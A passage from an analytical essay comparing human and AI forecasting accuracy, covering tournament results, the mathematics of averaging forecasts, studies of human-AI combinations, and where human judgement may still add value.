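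| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −6.5 to 6, so either team could be several points better. The p-value does not mean that the teams are 93.5% likely to be equal. Good Judgment's remark in July that Pros had led every season "by a large margin" was fair when written, but the 2026 results have made it out of date.

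Pros beat bots more clearly as individuals than as a team. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot, yet the Pro and bot teams almost tied, so combining forecasts must have helped the bots more. This may be because the Pros could read one another's forecasts and comments, which would leave less independent error to average out. In the summer, Pros still took the top four individual places. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding bots indiscriminately did not help.

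AI systems came first, second and fifth in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to anyone, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The newsletter Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, treats such placings as closer to exhibition results than to a strict test.

According to the same newsletter, top human forecasters already use AI for research. This complicates all these comparisons, because some "human" scores may come from people who had a model's help. If so, a tie with the bots is discouraging for the four-stage procedure, because it means people with a model did no better than models alone.

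### Why a tie does not show whether combining helps

Suppose an analyst gives two events probabilities of 90% and 50%, a model gives them 50% and 90%, and both events happen. The analyst and the model each have an average Brier score of 0.13. Averaging their forecasts gives 70% for each event, which improves the score to 0.09. If the model had given the same forecasts as the analyst, they would still have tied at 0.13, but averaging would have gained nothing. The gain from combining forecasts depends on whether people and models make different mistakes, which can't be determined by comparing their average scores.

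Metaculus's spring results allow a rough estimate. If the Pros gave probability p to what happened and the bots gave q, the mean of the two is (p + q)/2. Its score is above the midpoint of the two teams' scores by about

100 × d²/8, where d = ln(q/p)

The published confidence interval implies that d was typically about 0.18, so averaging the two teams' forecasts would have scored about 0.4 points above the midpoint of their scores. That midpoint was 0.6 points below the Pros' score. A simple average would therefore have scored about the same as the Pros and only slightly better than the bots.

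The summer teams seem to have disagreed more. If they also shared about 100 questions, d was typically about 0.32, and the average of their forecasts would have scored about one point higher than the Pros. That is equivalent to giving the outcome 50.5% instead of 50%. These estimates treat all question types alike and weight the teams equally, so better weights might gain more. Metaculus has both teams' forecasts and could calculate the combined score exactly.

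### Studies that scored people and models together

The broadest review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where it outperformed people.

This standard is hard to meet. In the theory section's example, advice raised a person's accuracy from 75% to 78.8%, but the combination fails the review's test because the model alone would have reached 80%.

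The experiments in the review mostly predate current language models, so its average is out of date. But it also found that combinations tend to do worse when the model is the stronger partner, and this is more worrying now that models are stronger in more tasks. Later results partly fit this pattern. The doctors who used GPT-4 did not outscore GPT-4 alone, and adding the best human's judgement to Gemini 2.5 Pro's made venture forecasts worse. However, mixed groups of doctors and models were more accurate than either kind alone when a fixed rule combined their separate answers. The loss can therefore be avoided in some cases, and it seems to depend heavily on who or what combines the judgements.

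An earlier forecasting programme had better results. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition in the late 2010s. In *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) report on one system from the competition, with 1,085 people and 398 questions. The combined system was more accurate than a human-only baseline, and skilled forecasters who saw machine forecasts did better than those who saw only historical data. Because the machine forecasts came mainly from statistical models of past data and the comparison was with people alone, the programme shows that modest models can help people. It doesn't show whether people can improve the forecasts of a strong model, which organisations now need to know.

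*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) is the closest recent test of mixed forecasts. It compared prediction markets with human traders, AI traders or both on whether published findings would replicate. The mixed market was clearly the most accurate in one field, the human-only market did best in at least two, and the AI-only market came slightly ahead of the mixed one in another. The numbers were small, and in that last field the AI-only market got three outcomes right and the mixed market two. The study gives no general reason to expect a mixed market to do better than the more accurate of the human-only and AI-only markets.

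### A pilot on how people use the model

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, looked for large differences between people that an average can hide. The study included 77 students and other adults in Berkeley, California, who worked in teams of three but entered their own forecasts on questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. Thirty-five participants had no AI, and 42 could use one of four models, ranging from a small version of Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro.

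Ming then sorted the 42 by how they used the model. "Automators" adopted its answer with little thought of their own, "validators" used it to check a guess they already had, and "cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

| Forecasters | Number | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
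| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| All 42 with AI | 42 | 13.6 |
| The four models alone | | 5.5 |
| Market price | | 3.5 |

The row for all 42 is the average of the three groups, weighted by their size. Access to a model improved the average score only from 14.7 to 13.6, while the models alone scored 5.5. People with a model stronger than themselves did much worse than the model alone, which fits the 2024 review.

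The nine cyborgs were the exception. Ming writes that they matched or beat the market, but their mean was slightly worse than the market's (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 4.1). They scored better than the two best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, which both scored 4.6. They also scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's points of view. Among everyone who used AI, these traits were weakly linked to accuracy, and the link was statistically significant only for seeing other people's points of view.

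The validators are the most relevant group for the four-stage procedure, because they made a guess and then consulted a model, which is close to its first two stages. They did worse than both people without AI and a constant answer of 50%. Ming says that they used the model to support their reasoning instead of challenging it. A procedure that asks for an unaided estimate therefore also needs a challenge that the analyst cannot treat as a formality.

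All of this is tentative. Nobody assigned people to a style, so better forecasters may have chosen the better style. Teammates also influenced one another, so the nine people don't count as nine independent cases.

Some of the numbers are hard to explain, too. Automators supposedly adopted the model's answers, yet they scored worse on average than the weakest model alone (7.1). One participant, whom Ming excluded, had a negative Brier score, which is impossible. The scores of people without AI vary very little, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. Each team forecast ten questions, and a single forecast of 80% for an event that doesn't happen adds 6.4 points to a ten-question average, so luck alone should have spread the scores more widely. Ming calls the study a pilot and is preparing a larger replication. Until that appears, the pilot is better used as a source of hypotheses than as evidence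 that a fifth of people can improve on a model.

A side experiment came closer to testing a model that challenges people without giving them an answer. Thirty other people used a small model that gave them questions but no forecast. Of them, 30% worked as cyborgs, compared with 21% in the main study, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who would have copied an answer scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. Participants disliked this model and rated it 1 or 2 out of 10.

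### Where people may still matter

The case that people add private information rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. A model cannot use a fact it does not have, and an analyst may have heard from a supplier that a factory is about to close. Tournaments cannot measure this advantage because they use public questions. Company records show that staff who overrode forecasting software made little good use of information the software lacked. An analyst can also give the fact to the model, if confidentiality allows. AI forecasting companies already do something similar. The British company Mantic, for example, supplies its system with paywalled data.

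Tournaments also leave out the work of choosing and wording questions, because entrants receive finished ones. Telling the Future argues that producing accurate forecasts may now be easier than working out how to use them, since decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change that. This seems right, but its author expects AI to help here too. People can also check that a model has read the right material. The newsletter mentions that AI systems can't open some web pages and make mistakes in applying probability. A person can fix both problems without overruling the forecast on a hunch.

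Some evidence suggests that people do better than AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Many business decisions depend on such questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute thought in late 2026 that the systems were still behind top superforecasters. But this is a second-hand account of a test of older models, and the institute is still working on a better measure.

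There is hardly any evidence about how well models forecast over long horizons. Tournament questions usually resolve within months. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well at 300 days as ordinary forecasters did at 60. That shows human skill at less than a year, but it isn't evidence of skill at ten years. Astral Codex Ten reports only one known study of 25-year forecasts, and it tested only people. It may be reasonable to keep people involved when nobody knows how well a model performs, but nobody knows how well people perform over long horizons either.

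People and models may also share a bias. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human forecasters and AI systems have both underestimated AI progress year after year, so an average of their forecasts would also have been too low.

Responsibility is a reason to involve people even when they don't improve accuracy. A hospital or a ministry may need a named person who can explain a decision and answer for it. That person can decide whether to act, how much risk to accept and when to reassess without changing the model's probability. If they do change it, the organisation should score the change like any other forecast, since being responsible for a decision does not make someone better at predicting its outcome.
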